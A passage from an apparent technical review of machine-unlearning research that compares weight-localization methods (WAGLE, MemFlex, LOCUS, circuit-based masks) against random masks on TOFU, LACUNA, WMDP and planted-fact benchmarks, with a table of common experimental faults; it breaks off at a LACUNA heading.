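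Habbati and colleagues used this procedure with a margin of 5 points, treating each of ten forgotten classes as a pair. They ran each class with three seeds and averaged those runs before testing, because treating all 30 runs as independent would have overstated the evidence. On CIFAR-100, prototype recovery varied so much between classes that they could establish neither a difference nor equivalence between the SalUn mask and the random mask. They estimate that establishing one or the other would require about 40 classes.

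They set the margin at 5 points, slightly above the 3 to 4 points of variation between seeds on CIFAR-10, and judged that a smaller difference would not matter to an attacker. The judgment about attackers is the better reason, since a margin based on noise alone would make equivalence easier to claim in a noisier experiment. The margin should also be small compared with the effect under study. In their linear-classifier test, models unlearned with SalUn and retrained models differed by only about 5 to 6 points, so a margin of 5 is generous. The conclusion still holds because the differences between the masks were at most 0.6 points.

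The pairs also have to be independent. For AUES, Lee and colleagues calculate p-values by randomly swapping points between the two arms' curves at each value of $\alpha$. But all the points on a curve come from the same two models, so they tend to be high or low together. Swapping them separately probably understates how much the area varies by chance and makes differences look more significant than they are. Comparing one area per trained model in each arm would avoid this.

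### Common faults

| Fault | How it shows in the results | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Converting a method to another unit | The method does worse than in its original form | Test both units, each with its own random control |
| Counting units of different sizes | One arm changes more parameters than another | Set the budget in parameters |
| Using a very large budget | All masks overlap heavily and perform alike | Report the overlap and test smaller budgets |
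| Using only a uniform random control | The method's advantage disappears against a layer-matched control | Include both random controls |
| Giving only one method retain-set data | The method beats forget-set scores but not the Fisher ratio | Give every score the same data and contrast |
| Using one arm's learning rate for all | Another arm barely changes, or improves at a higher rate | Search the same wide range for every arm |
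| Tuning on the test data | Scores fall on new data, most of all for the arm with the most trials | Tune on separate data with equal trials |
| Letting frozen weights move | Weights outside the mask differ from their starting values | Restore them and clear their momentum at each step |
| Comparing single stopping points | One arm forgets more and the other retains more | Compare whole curves or match retention |
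| Relying on exact matches | Extraction strength is low although answers are nearly verbatim | Also measure the share of correct tokens |
| Using one trained model | Error bars are small, but the ranking changes on a new model | Use several training seeds, shared by all arms |
| Treating related runs as independent | Error bars shrink as runs on the same model or class accumulate | Average those runs before testing |
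| Treating a large p-value as equivalence | The confidence interval includes differences that would matter | Fix a margin in advance and use TOST |
| Testing only outputs | Brief retraining brings the answers back | Add recovery tests, with a retrained model as reference |

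## Results in language-model unlearning and fine-tuning

Most published methods for choosing which of a language model's weights to change in unlearning combine the same quantities as the simple scores, namely weights, activations and gradients on the forget set, often with a correction based on the retain set. Comparing a localization method with a baseline therefore often means comparing two similar scores. A few studies test methods that select weights using an account of how the model recalls a fact, and their results are more favourable to localization.

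### What the localization methods compute

Lee and colleagues' Activations method scores a value vector $v_i$ by averaging $|c_{i,t}|\,\lVert v_i\rVert$ over the tokens $t$ of a forget-set answer, where $c_{i,t}$ is the vector's coefficient at that token. This product is the length of $c_{i,t}v_i$, which is what the vector adds to the MLP block's output. The score is almost a Wanda score for the whole vector. All the weights in $v_i$ are multiplied by the same coefficient, so the root of the sum of their squared Wanda scores is $\lVert v_i\rVert$ times the norm of the coefficient over the tokens, whereas Activations uses the mean absolute coefficient. Activations doesn't use the retain set, so a vector that is active on all text can score highly.

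WAGLE scores each weight $w$ using its gradient $g_f$ on the forget set and its gradient $g_r$ on the retain set:

$$w\,g_f-\frac{1}{\gamma}\,g_r\,g_f = g_f\left(w-\frac{g_r}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ estimates the average second derivative of the retain loss. The bracket is roughly the value the weight would have after one step that lowers the retain loss. If the model already fits the retain set well, $g_r$ is close to zero and the score reduces to $w\cdot g$, the SNIP product with its sign kept. SNIP would rank weights with products of 3 and −3 equally, while WAGLE would rank one near the top and the other near the bottom.

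MemFlex replaces the answers in the data with random ones, computes the gradient for each value vector, and averages the gradients over several repetitions. The version Lee and colleagues ran selects a vector if its forget-set gradient is large and has a cosine similarity below 0.95 with its retain-set gradient. That limit excludes only vectors whose two gradients point in nearly the same direction, so much of the selection may depend on gradient size.

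GRAIL compares gradients on the material to be forgotten (the forget set) with gradients on the material to be kept (the retain set). FILA, which was designed for LoRA, initializes LoRA's added matrices using the ratio of forget-set to retain-set Fisher scores. Qian and colleagues use the same ratio to rank value vectors.

| Method | Main ingredient | Uses the retain set? | Closest simple score |
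|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Size of a vector's contribution to the output | No | Wanda |
| WAGLE | Weight times forget-set gradient | Yes | SNIP |
| MemFlex | Size and direction of the gradient | Yes | Gradient size |
| GRAIL | Gradients on both kinds of data | Yes | Gradient size |
| FILA | Ratio of Fisher scores | Yes | Fisher ratio |

None of these methods requires an explanation of how the model retrieves a fact. If one of them performs worse than a random mask, that is evidence against a gradient or activation score, but it is little evidence about selecting parameters based on a known mechanism.

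### Random masks on TOFU

Lee and colleagues compared the first three methods with random masks on TOFU, using 10% of its questions as the forget set and the rest as the retain set. In every condition, they trained 10% of the value vectors with the NPO objective. Random-mask results are averages over three draws, with standard deviations. Higher values are better on both measures.

| Selection | AUES, Llama 3.1 8B | AUES, OLMo 2 7B | MU95, Llama 3.1 8B | MU95, OLMo 2 7B |
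|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 ± 0.005 | 0.582 ± 0.001 | −14.87 ± 0.33 | −14.13 ± 0.22 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 | −16.61 | −15.17 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 | −16.84 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 | −15.97 | −16.53 |

Random masks scored best on both measures with both models, though some of the leads are small. On Llama, WAGLE's AUES is within one standard deviation of the random result, and the table gives no spread for the localization methods. On OLMo, random masks beat the best of the three methods by 0.040 in AUES, far more than the variation between random draws.

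To bring each condition close to complete forgetting, Lee and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00006 for random masks, 0.00004 for MemFlex and 0.00001 for Activations and WAGLE. Since the selected vectors reached this point at lower rates, they evidently responded more strongly to training on the forget set than random ones did, as expected of vectors chosen for their gradients or activity. However, this stronger response did not give a better balance between forgetting and retention.

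The MU95 values also show that all the arms fell far short of real forgetting. Before unlearning, the models scored −20.37 and −21.10. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to about −1.3 in base-10 logarithms and −3.0 in natural logarithms. Even with the best mask, a statistical test could therefore easily distinguish the unlearned model from one never trained on the forget set, at least while the unlearned model kept 95% of its utility.

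Lee and colleagues compared WAGLE with random masks on Llama in three variations of the experiment. One halved the budget, one replaced NPO with RMU (an objective that pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text towards a random direction), and one used WAGLE in its original form, which selects 80% of individual weights.

| Variation | Random AUES | WAGLE AUES | Random MU95 | WAGLE MU95 |
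|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of value vectors, NPO | 0.521 ± 0.004 | 0.526 | −14.34 ± 0.48 | −16.82 |
| 10% of value vectors, RMU | 0.493 ± 0.003 | 0.498 | −18.95 ± 0.28 | −19.15 |
| 80% of single weights, NPO | 0.536 ± 0.001 | 0.532 | −11.40 ± 0.02 | −13.54 |

WAGLE was slightly ahead on AUES in the first two rows and behind on MU95 in all three, although the RMU difference in MU95 is within the noise. The last row is the fairest test of WAGLE, because converting single weights to whole vectors can't explain the result there. It also shows the largest MU95 difference relative to the variation between random draws, even though two masks of that size must overlap heavily.

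The experiments have no magnitude, Fisher or layer-matched control, so they don't show whether a simple score would have beaten the random masks, but they rule out a large benefit from these three methods on this task. Lee and colleagues then trained facts into a known region to test whether even a correct location would have helped. The next section covers that experiment.

### Ten selection methods on Natural-TOFU

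Qian and colleagues included the missing Fisher baseline. They tested Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B on Natural-TOFU, which is built from TOFU, and let each method train about 6 million parameters in the value vectors. For Llama, this is less than 0.1% of the model, a much smaller share than Lee and colleagues allowed.

They were testing a method of their own, which scores a value vector by how the first unlearning step would affect four kinds of behaviour:

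$$s=\frac{e_F-\max(e_R,\,e_P,\,0)}{|e_N|+\epsilon}$$

The term $e_F$ is the predicted gain in forgetting, $e_R$ is the predicted damage to the retain set, and $e_P$ is the predicted damage to other behaviour that the developers want to protect. The term $e_N$ is the effect on neutral text, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Each effect is an inner product between the gradient of a test loss and the direction of the unlearning step, restricted to the vector being scored. A vector with a predicted gain of 5, damages of 2 and 3, and a neutral effect of 1 would score about 2. This Intervention Score is another gradient score with a contrast, but it takes the unlearning objective into account. A second component, DIR-R, re-evaluates the mask at step 160 of 200 and exchanges up to 10% of the vectors if a short trial suggests that this would help.

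The outcome measure is forgetting gain minus damage to other abilities. The table gives the full method's margin over each competitor, so a smaller number means a stronger competitor.

| Competing selection | Margin with NPO | Margin with SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.0022 | 0.0007 |
| Relative Fisher (FILA) | 0.0034 | −0.0008 |
| Random | 0.0048 | 0.0070 |
| Activation patching on MLP blocks | 0.0298 | 0.0981 |
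| Storage score | 0.0328 | 0.1623 |
| Activation-Down | 0.0396 | 0.1493 |
| Activation | 0.0410 | 0.1547 |
| MemFlex | 0.0948 | 0.2102 |
| Projected Causal | 0.1109 | 0.1318 |
| WAGLE | 0.1365 | 0.2978 |

GRAIL, relative Fisher and random selection scored highest with both NPO and SimNPO. GRAIL and relative Fisher, both contrastive gradient scores, beat random selection by at most 0.008. Random selection beat patching-based selection by about 0.025 with NPO and 0.091 with SimNPO. WAGLE came last with both objectives, consistent with its poor results against random masks in the earlier study.

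Qian and colleagues call the margins descriptive because each is the sum of two differences measured on separate sets of runs: the lead of the Intervention Score with a fixed mask over the competitor, and the gain from adding DIR-R. That gain is the same for every competitor, 0.0020 with NPO and 0.0051 with SimNPO, so it cannot affect their order, though it does affect whether the new method appears to win. With SimNPO, the fixed mask was 0.0059 behind relative Fisher and 0.0044 behind GRAIL, and the deficit against GRAIL became a lead only when DIR-R was added. Against random masks, the fixed mask led by 0.0028 with NPO and 0.0018 with SimNPO. These figures have no confidence intervals, so it is unclear whether such small differences are real.

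### The reversal on LACUNA

Random masks lost their advantage on LACUNA, the benchmark by Boglioni and colleagues in which a model must forget personal details of invented people. Qian and colleagues ran the same ten selections on OLMo 3 7B with four kinds of detail (email address, driver's licence, birth city and phone number) and three seeds for each. The last two columns give each method's rank on Natural-TOFU. The other figures are the outcomes themselves, so higher is better.

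| Selection | LACUNA, NPO | LACUNA, SimNPO | Natural-TOFU rank, NPO | Natural-TOFU rank, SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Causal | 6.54 | 1.33 | 9 | 5 |
| MemFlex | 6.37 | 1.75 | 8 | 9 |
| WAGLE | 6.25 | 1.47 | 10 | 10 |
| Activation | 6.17 | 1.59 | 7 | 7 |
| Activation-Down | 6.17 | 1.59 | 6 | 6 |
| Storage score | 5.84 | 1.49 | 5 | 8 |
| GRAIL | 5.61 | 1.58 | 1 | 2 |
| FILA | 5.36 | 1.61 | 2 | 1 |
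| Random | 5.11 | 1.04 | 3 | 3 |
| Activation patching on MLP blocks | 5.09 | 1.32 | 4 | 4 |

Random masks came ninth with NPO and last with SimNPO. The NPO ranking nearly reverses the Natural-TOFU ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.84. With SimNPO the correlation is −0.15, so success on one benchmark barely predicted success on the other. Averaged over the two objectives, a fixed mask chosen by the Intervention Score beat random masks by 1.12 points and relative Fisher by 0.70 (95% interval 0.38 to 1.02).

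The benchmarks differ in model, data and evaluation, so the reversal has several possible causes. One is that LACUNA trained its facts into regions chosen in advance, while TOFU models learn theirs through ordinary fine-tuning. A score that detects where the forget set's effects are concentrated would therefore have more to detect in LACUNA. Whatever the cause, the two sets of results contradict the general claim that random masks are as good as the alternatives, and they also count against the claim that WAGLE or MemFlex reliably finds the right weights.

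The ranking of methods also depended on the kind of detail. With gradient difference as the objective, all eight methods that Qian and colleagues compared with their own did better on birth cities, by 5.9 to 28.5 points. On the other three details, Qian and colleagues' method did better in most comparisons. FILA, for instance, led it by 18.6 points on birth cities but trailed by 5.2 on driver's licences, 3.7 on email addresses and 2.0 on phone numbers. Results also varied by seed, and on driver's licences the new method was 17.0 points ahead of Projected Causal with one seed and 10.3 behind with another.

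Qian and colleagues tested their complete method directly against three competitors for NPO and three for SimNPO. It had the higher average in all six comparisons, by 0.43 to 0.85 points. These comparisons are stronger evidence than the Natural-TOFU margins because both sides used the same details and seeds. But Projected Causal scored 5.76 in these runs and 6.54 in the earlier set. That difference is larger than the 0.43 points by which it trailed their method, so a score from one set of runs cannot serve as a baseline for another.

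### Training the components that look up a fact

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) makes the best case for mechanistic localization in unlearning. It distinguishes two ways of choosing parts of a model. Output tracing, which includes causal tracing and attribution patching, picks the components that most affect the final answer. The paper's alternative targets fact lookup, the stage at which MLP blocks add information about a subject, such as the sport an athlete plays, to the model's internal representation. Later components extract that information and turn it into an answer.

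Output tracing tends to select extraction components because many facts share them and they have a large effect on the output. Training these components may stop the model from answering in one format but leave the athlete's sport in the internal representation, so a question in another format could still retrieve it. Training the lookup stage should change what the model represents about the athlete, and so affect answers in every format.

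Guo and colleagues located the lookup stage in two ways, depending on the data. For facts about athletes, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to predict the sport, and chose the MLP blocks in the layers where its accuracy rose quickly. They could not train such a classifier for CounterFact, a more varied collection of facts, because its answers do not fall into a few categories. Instead, they used path patching, which replaces the signal along a single route between two components, to find the components that write the answer directly. They then searched for the MLP blocks with the largest effect on the answer through those components.

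They fine-tuned only the selected components of Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B to give false answers about chosen facts, while preserving other facts and general text. In one task, the model had to assign a wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes. They then tested the same facts in multiple-choice form. Separately, they retrained the model on half of the altered facts to see whether the other half came back.

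Targeting fact lookup made the changes more robust in both tests, with fewer side effects, than output tracing or training the whole model. Classifiers trained on the internal activations also found less of the original information. Output tracing often did no better than training every component, and sometimes did worse. The main benefit of targeting lookup was that the forgetting held up better, which AUES and MU95 do not measure. A random mask could therefore match a lookup-based mask on those measures and still leave the facts easier to recover.

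Guo and colleagues used four controls: randomly chosen components, randomly chosen MLP blocks, all the MLP blocks, and the whole model. They gave the output-tracing, fact-lookup and random selections the same number of parameters, and report the same conclusions with every control. The random MLP blocks are the most informative control because they test whether training any MLP blocks would have been enough.

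The study lists no control that ranks weights by magnitude, gradient saliency or Fisher score. Fact lookup did beat attribution patching, a gradient-based ranking of components that takes little compute and multiplies a gradient by a difference in activations. A contrastive score such as the Fisher ratio, computed for each MLP block, might still have picked the same blocks as fact lookup. Guo and colleagues also searched over learning rates and loss weights for only three representative selections, so it is unclear how well the settings suited the others. Within those limits, the result supports the specific prediction about lookup and extraction, which a ranking by importance alone would not have suggested.

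Deletion by Example Localization, from *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (2024), is another positive case, although it concerns image classifiers. It resets the parameters its scoring rule rates as most critical for the forget set, then fine-tunes them. The paper reports better unlearning than both earlier localized methods and methods that train every parameter. The scoring rule also improved existing unlearning algorithms when combined with them, which is better evidence for the parameter selection than a comparison of complete methods. The rule draws on research into how networks memorize individual examples and does not depend on a circuit or lookup mechanism.

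### Activation patching followed by a gradient mask

The more recent *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) combines the two traditions in LOCUS, a method for removing hazardous knowledge. LOCUS begins with activation patching, pairing each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swapping activations between them in both directions. It keeps the 20% of layers with the largest effects, then repeats the search among the blocks in those layers and the weight matrices in those blocks. Within the selected matrices, it ranks individual weights by $|w\cdot g|$, the SNIP score, and usually keeps the top 1%. Finally, it removes directions associated with the hazardous questions and trains the selected weights for 100 steps, steering the updates away from directions that would harm other abilities.

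WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. On Qwen3 8B, LOCUS lowered WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's general performance. Gradient ascent on the whole model lowered accuracy to 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of general performance. The comparison is between complete methods, so the difference could come from LOCUS's selection, its removal of directions, its protected updates or all three.

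Das and Roy compared LOCUS's patching-based selection with random sets of the same number of matrices, applying the same intervention to both. At small and medium budgets, the patching-based selection generally lowered WMDP accuracy considerably more. The gap narrowed as the number of matrices grew, since a larger random set is more likely to include relevant ones. Because matrices in a transformer differ in size, the two selections may not have changed the same number of parameters. The comparison also covers only the drop in WMDP accuracy. A selection that affects the model more strongly will produce a bigger drop, as WAGLE and Activations did at low learning rates on TOFU, without necessarily balancing forgetting and retention better.

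Das and Roy ran no control that ranks matrices by magnitude, gradients or Fisher scores. The most useful one would be easy to add, because LOCUS already computes $|w\cdot g|$ inside the matrices it selects. Applying that score to the whole model, with the same number of weights, would show what activation patching contributes. In an ablation, replacing the patching-based selection with an unspecific one made the balance between forgetting and utility much worse, which suggests that some kind of selection matters to LOCUS.

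Recovery was slower after LOCUS than after the other complete methods. When Das and Roy fine-tuned the Qwen model on 100 biology questions, biology accuracy after LOCUS rose from 37.8% to 44.5% within 25 steps, while accuracy after gradient ascent rose from 38.9% to 61.0%. By step 100, accuracy after LOCUS had reached 58.4%, not far from the original 64.8%. These tests had no random-mask arm, so they don't show whether localization caused the slower recovery.

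### Localization that goes out of date

Training changes the model, so a selection made beforehand may become outdated. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, investigated whether a circuit found before training remains useful as training proceeds. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on tasks such as arithmetic and choosing the right pronoun, while also training on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, to preserve the models' ability to answer them. At intervals, they extracted the task's circuit again and added up how much each connection's effect had changed.

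When every parameter could change, the circuits shifted considerably, even on examples the model had answered correctly from the start. The attention parts changed more than the MLP parts. Chen and colleagues infer that a circuit-based mask can freeze components the model would have come to use for the task.

They tested this by training only the 800 weight matrices in the initial circuit. The control was a random 800 with the same proportions of attention and MLP matrices, which is stricter than a uniform random draw. On arithmetic, the circuit-based choice did better than training everything but had no substantial advantage over the random choice, so limiting the number of trainable parameters seems to have produced most of the benefit. The circuit-based choice outperformed the random one only when 3,000 or more matrices were trained. By then it included nearly 80% of the candidates, too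 many to show much localization.

The unlearning results were slightly different. Chen and colleagues compared making a model forget the biology questions in WMDP with making it forget induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. They measured forgetting as 1 minus accuracy on the target task, and retention as accuracy on OpenBookQA.

| Target | Selection | Forgetting | Retention |
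|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | All parameters | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| | Circuit | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Induction | All parameters | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| | Circuit | 0.955 | 0.367 |

On WMDP, the circuit-based choice beat the random one by 2.0 percentage points in forgetting and 1.6 in retention. On induction, the differences were 0.3 and 0.8 points. Guessing among WMDP's four options would give a forgetting score of 0.75, so the lead on that task could not have been much larger. According to Chen and colleagues, the differences were larger on WMDP because factual knowledge relies more on MLP blocks, whose part in the circuit changes less, so an early map of the circuit stays accurate for longer.

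They call the success of localization on such tasks an "illusion of effectiveness", but their results show a modest real advantage there. The explanation also fits TOFU badly. TOFU tests factual knowledge about fictitious authors, and the selections there were confined to MLP blocks, yet random masks kept up with or beat most of the alternatives. Staleness may limit localization for skills that depend on attention, but it may not be the main reason localization fails elsewhere.

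If staleness is the problem, a circuit taken from the model after fine-tuning should be a better mask. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic, found the circuit in the fine-tuned model, and used it to restrict a new run. Accuracy on both arithmetic and OpenBookQA was substantially higher than with the initial circuit. Because the procedure needs a complete training run before the restricted one, it is more useful for diagnosis than as a practical method. Movement and weight-change scores are computed from the same kind of complete run, so they would be the natural baselines for this procedure.

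Chen and colleagues also suggest that gradient-based selection predicts the course of training better than other kinds, because gradients indicate where the next steps will go. On arithmetic, circuits selected by edge attribution patching, a gradient approximation, changed less than those selected by a learned mask. This greater stability did not consistently come with higher accuracy. In the arithmetic experiment, the gradient method scored 73% and the learned mask 74% on arithmetic, and they scored 26% and 25% on OpenBookQA. In the pronoun experiment, the gradient method scored 91% and the learned mask 84% on the pronoun task, but they scored 28% and 30% on OpenBookQA.

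### Sparse fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning is an easier test than unlearning because it mainly requires learning the new task. Xu and Zhang found in 2024 that, with a suitably high learning rate, training a small random subset of weights could match standard methods such as LoRA on a range of tasks while training fewer parameters.

*SliceFine* (2025) extends the idea to slices, small sets of rows or columns of a weight matrix. It argues that training almost any slice of a pretrained network can be enough to adapt the network to a new task, because different slices have similar spectral properties and the frozen weights already supply useful features. The paper reports that this method, which adds no new parameters, matches leading methods for efficient fine-tuning on language and vision tasks. For localization, good performance after training a chosen set of weights is therefore very weak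 evidence that those weights were already connected with the task.

Selecting which weights to train can still help. *GEM* (2025) favours weights with a high $|g|/|w|$, the size of the gradient relative to the weight's existing value, and uses the entropy of each layer's weights to decide how many to train there. It reports better accuracy than full fine-tuning on some tasks while updating about 0.1% of the parameters. For a given gradient, GEM's ratio falls as the weight gets larger, whereas SNIP's score rises. A weight of 0.001 with a gradient of 5 scores 0.005 under SNIP and 5,000 under GEM's ratio. Favouring small weights makes sense for GEM because it is meant to change weights, not delete them. However, the ratio fails the rescaling test, because rescaling a ReLU unit by a factor of 10 divides the ratio by 100 for its incoming weights and multiplies it by 100 for its outgoing ones.

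Selecting weights helps most clearly when the selected weights are not trained further. In the grafting experiments by Panigrahi and colleagues, which involved no further training, learned masks outperformed both Fisher and random masks. Training a small random mask lets gradient descent find new values for the weights in it, while a graft can use only the changes that full fine-tuning made to its weights.

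## Tests in which the storage location is known

When a localization mask does no better than a random one in unlearning, either the method chose the wrong weights or choosing the right weights doesn't help. For a fact a model learned in ordinary training, nobody can tell which explanation is correct.

Planting a fact in chosen weights avoids the circularity of checking one localization method against another. Experimenters train the model on the fact while allowing only those weights to change. They can then compare the weights that a localization method selects with the known location, or apply unlearning there and elsewhere and compare the results.

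*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a general technique for training a fact into a chosen part of a network. During the backward pass, the technique multiplies the gradients by masks that depend on the training example, so the experimenter can control which data change which parts of the network. A planted location contains everything that training on the fact changed, but the model also needs its other weights to process a question and produce an answer.

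### What planting may distort

A model may not store planted facts in the way it stores facts it learns normally. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small language models on simple stories, repeating 100 of them 128 times so that the models memorized them. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They looked for the neurons responsible for the memorization with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradient at a neuron as its activation rises from zero to its actual value. Deleting those neurons removed the memorized random strings with little other damage, but it was much less effective on the repeated stories without random strings.

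Ghosal and colleagues conclude that models memorize natural text using the same components they use for language in general. They also prove that, in a simplified linear network, gradient descent does not reach a solution that separates the two. Planting imposes a separation that ordinary training would probably not produce.

The separation can also be incomplete. When Ghosal and colleagues let repeated stories change only certain MLP neurons, and let all other text change only the remaining ones, the model learned more slowly and predicted new text less well. Deleting the neurons reserved for memorization made those predictions even worse, because the other neurons had come to depend on them, and the damage grew as training went on.

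Planting also leaves a model's existing knowledge where it is. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a model called experts. Masking gradients keeps new hazardous text from changing the original experts, but doesn't remove the knowledge they already hold. Even with two further mechanisms for moving that knowledge, deleting the new experts left 30.5 to 36.6 points of performance on WMDP's biology questions in the remaining weights, which a separate clean-up step had to remove. Most planting experiments avoid this problem by using invented people or events that the model cannot have read about.

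### Finding injected sentences

*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) introduced two benchmarks, INJ and DEL. INJ (for "injection") uses 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data was collected. For each sentence, the experimenters randomly chose 0.1% or 1% of a model's value vectors and trained only those until the model had memorized the sentence. A localization method then selected a fixed share of the neurons in each layer, where each neuron corresponds to one value vector. Its score was recall, the share of the trained vectors that it found.

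DEL (for "deletion") uses text that the models had memorized in pretraining, so the true location is unknown. The experimenters switched off the selected neurons and measured how much less accurately the model reproduced the target text, and how much less accurately it reproduced other memorized texts. They tested five methods:

- Activations is the score that Lee and colleagues later used for unlearning.
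- Integrated gradients is the method described above.
- Zero-Out switches off one neuron at a time and records the rise in the loss, which is the same idea as Mozer and Smolensky's relevance.
- Slimming, adapted from pruning, trains a mask that keeps the loss on the target text low while a penalty shrinks the mask's values.
- Hard Concrete, also adapted from pruning, trains a similar mask but pushes its values towards 0 or 1.

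The table gives recall on INJ when the experimenters injected 0.1% of the vectors and each method selected 0.1%. For DEL, it gives the percentage-point drop in accuracy after switching off 0.5% of the neurons.

| Method | INJ recall (%), GPT2-XL | INJ recall (%), Pythia 2.8B | DEL, GPT2-XL: target / other texts | DEL, Pythia 2.8B: target / other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 47.5 | 48.5 | 57.1 / 4.8 | 53.2 / 10.5 |
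| Slimming | 35.4 | 48.3 | 57.8 / 6.4 | 45.1 / 7.0 |
| Zero-Out | 14.3 | 16.5 | 46.1 / 4.8 | 25.9 / 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.8 | 18.0 | 40.8 / 3.4 | 30.3 / 2.1 |
| Activations | 7.5 | 21.6 | 29.5 / 4.7 | 25.5 / 6.1 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.3 |

Every method found far more of the injected vectors than random selection. The two methods from pruning did best, and Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because these methods evaluate many neurons together. Zero-Out's results support that explanation. The method did about as well as integrated gradients even though it measures the exact effect of removing each neuron alone, so its weakness cannot come from an inaccurate approximation. The effects of removing single neurons do not add up to the effect of removing them together, as expected from the cross terms in the Taylor expansion.

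The trained masks take much more compute than the scores used as baselines elsewhere, because each sentence requires its own optimization. Activations is the only method here that takes as little compute as those baselines. Chang and colleagues rank Activations last, but it beat integrated gradients on both Pythia models when 0.1% of the vectors were injected. On the 6.9-billion-parameter version, its recall was 34.0%, against 29.3% for integrated gradients. Chang and colleagues did not test magnitude, gradient saliency or Fisher scores. Only the injected vectors had changed, so the weight-change score would have been trivial to run. A planting benchmark therefore has to withhold the original model from localization methods, or the task is too easy.

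Recall may understate how well the methods work, because some of the trained vectors may not have helped memorize the sentence. Chang and colleagues tried to limit this problem by injecting fewer vectors. When they went from 1% to 0.1%, every method's recall rose, even though the recall of a random selection fell tenfold.

On DEL, none of the methods isolated a single text. Hard Concrete erased the most of the target text on Pythia 2.8B, but it also did the most damage to the model's recall of other texts. Switching off the neurons it found for one postal address made GPT2-XL worse at reproducing other addresses. The method may have been imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for several related texts. DEL cannot distinguish these explanations because the true storage location is unknown.

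Chang and colleagues deleted neurons instead of training them because deletion gives an experimenter little freedom to change the model's behaviour. They argued that training could succeed even on the wrong neurons.

### Unlearning in the right place and the wrong place

Lee and colleagues tested that possibility directly. They used TOFU, with 10% of its questions as the forget set, and proceeded as follows:

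1. They fine-tuned the whole model on the retain set only. The result, $\theta_r$, is the model that perfect unlearning should recover.
2. They drew a random 10% of the value vectors as the target region and trained only those vectors on the forget set. This gave a model $\theta_o$ that knew the forget set, with a known location for the change.
3. They drew another random 10% of the value vectors from outside the target region.
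4. Starting from $\theta_o$, they unlearned the forget set twice, once by training only the target region (Oracle) and once by training only the other region (Random).

Both regions are random draws of the same size, so the only systematic difference between them is whether they contain the planted facts. Within each objective, the two arms also used the same learning rate. Besides NPO and RMU, the objectives included WGA, a form of gradient ascent that gives more weight to tokens the model predicts confidently, and DPO, which trains the model to prefer a version of "I don't know" over the original answer. The table shows averages over five seeds, and higher values are better.

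| Objective | Model | AUES, Random | AUES, Oracle | MU95, Random | MU95, Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.586 | 0.593 | −10.33 | −10.00 |
| WGA | OLMo 2 7B | 0.609 | 0.605 | −13.88 | −13.77 |
| NPO | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.625 | 0.619 | −9.45 | −8.56 |
| NPO | OLMo 2 7B | 0.638 | 0.639 | −14.19 | −14.33 |
| DPO | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.497 | 0.492 | −13.26 | −13.60 |
| DPO | OLMo 2 7B | 0.561 | 0.568 | −13.62 | −13.52 |
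| RMU | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.506 | 0.502 | −13.75 | −13.64 |
| RMU | OLMo 2 7B | 0.437 | 0.439 | −12.95 | −13.62 |

The planted region did better than the random one in nine of the sixteen comparisons and worse in seven, and every p-value was above 0.3. Lee and colleagues repeated the NPO comparison with three seeds on LUME, a dataset of invented personal records. The AUES was 0.482 in the planted region and 0.473 in the random one (p = 0.44).

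These p-values alone do not rule out a benefit, but Lee and colleagues also report the average size of the seed-by-seed gaps, which is enough to reconstruct rough 90% confidence intervals for the TOFU results. For AUES, all eight intervals lie within about 0.03 of zero, so the correct location is unlikely to give a larger benefit than that. The MU95 results are less precise and are consistent with a benefit of up to about 1.6.

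Pairing the runs by seed would also lower the p-value for the planted region's lead of 0.89 in MU95, with NPO on Llama, from the reported 0.31 to about 0.04. But chance alone would produce about one such result in sixteen comparisons, and the next most consistent gap, with NPO on OLMo, favoured the random region.

All four objectives measure only the model's final outputs or its activations at one layer, and none specifies which values the value vectors should return to. To test whether this kept the Oracle arm from benefiting from its advantage, Lee and colleagues trained each region of the Llama model to make the output of every MLP block match the corresponding output in $\theta_r$. The planted region can match these outputs exactly by returning to the values it had before the planting. The random region is not guaranteed to have an exact solution, but it matched the outputs to a comparable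 degree and gave similar forgetting and retention.

For example, suppose planting a fact added a vector $d$ to one value vector, which has a coefficient of 2 when the model reads a question about that fact. The block's output then shifts by $2d$. If another value vector has a coefficient of 4 on the same question, subtracting $d/2$ from it cancels the shift. On a different question, where the two coefficients are 2 and 1, the same change cancels only a quarter of the shift. By adjusting many vectors, training can cancel the shift on many questions at once.

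Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning does not require changing one particular set of parameters. Their evidence is strong for the balance between forgetting and retention, which they measured, but it does not show whether the facts are gone. In the Random arm, the planted vectors stayed frozen, so they kept exactly the values they had after training on the forget set. Unlearning changed other weights to counteract them. Later training might undo that, but they did not test how easily the facts came back. They also caution that their results may not apply to models that learned the facts with all their weights free to change.

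### LACUNA

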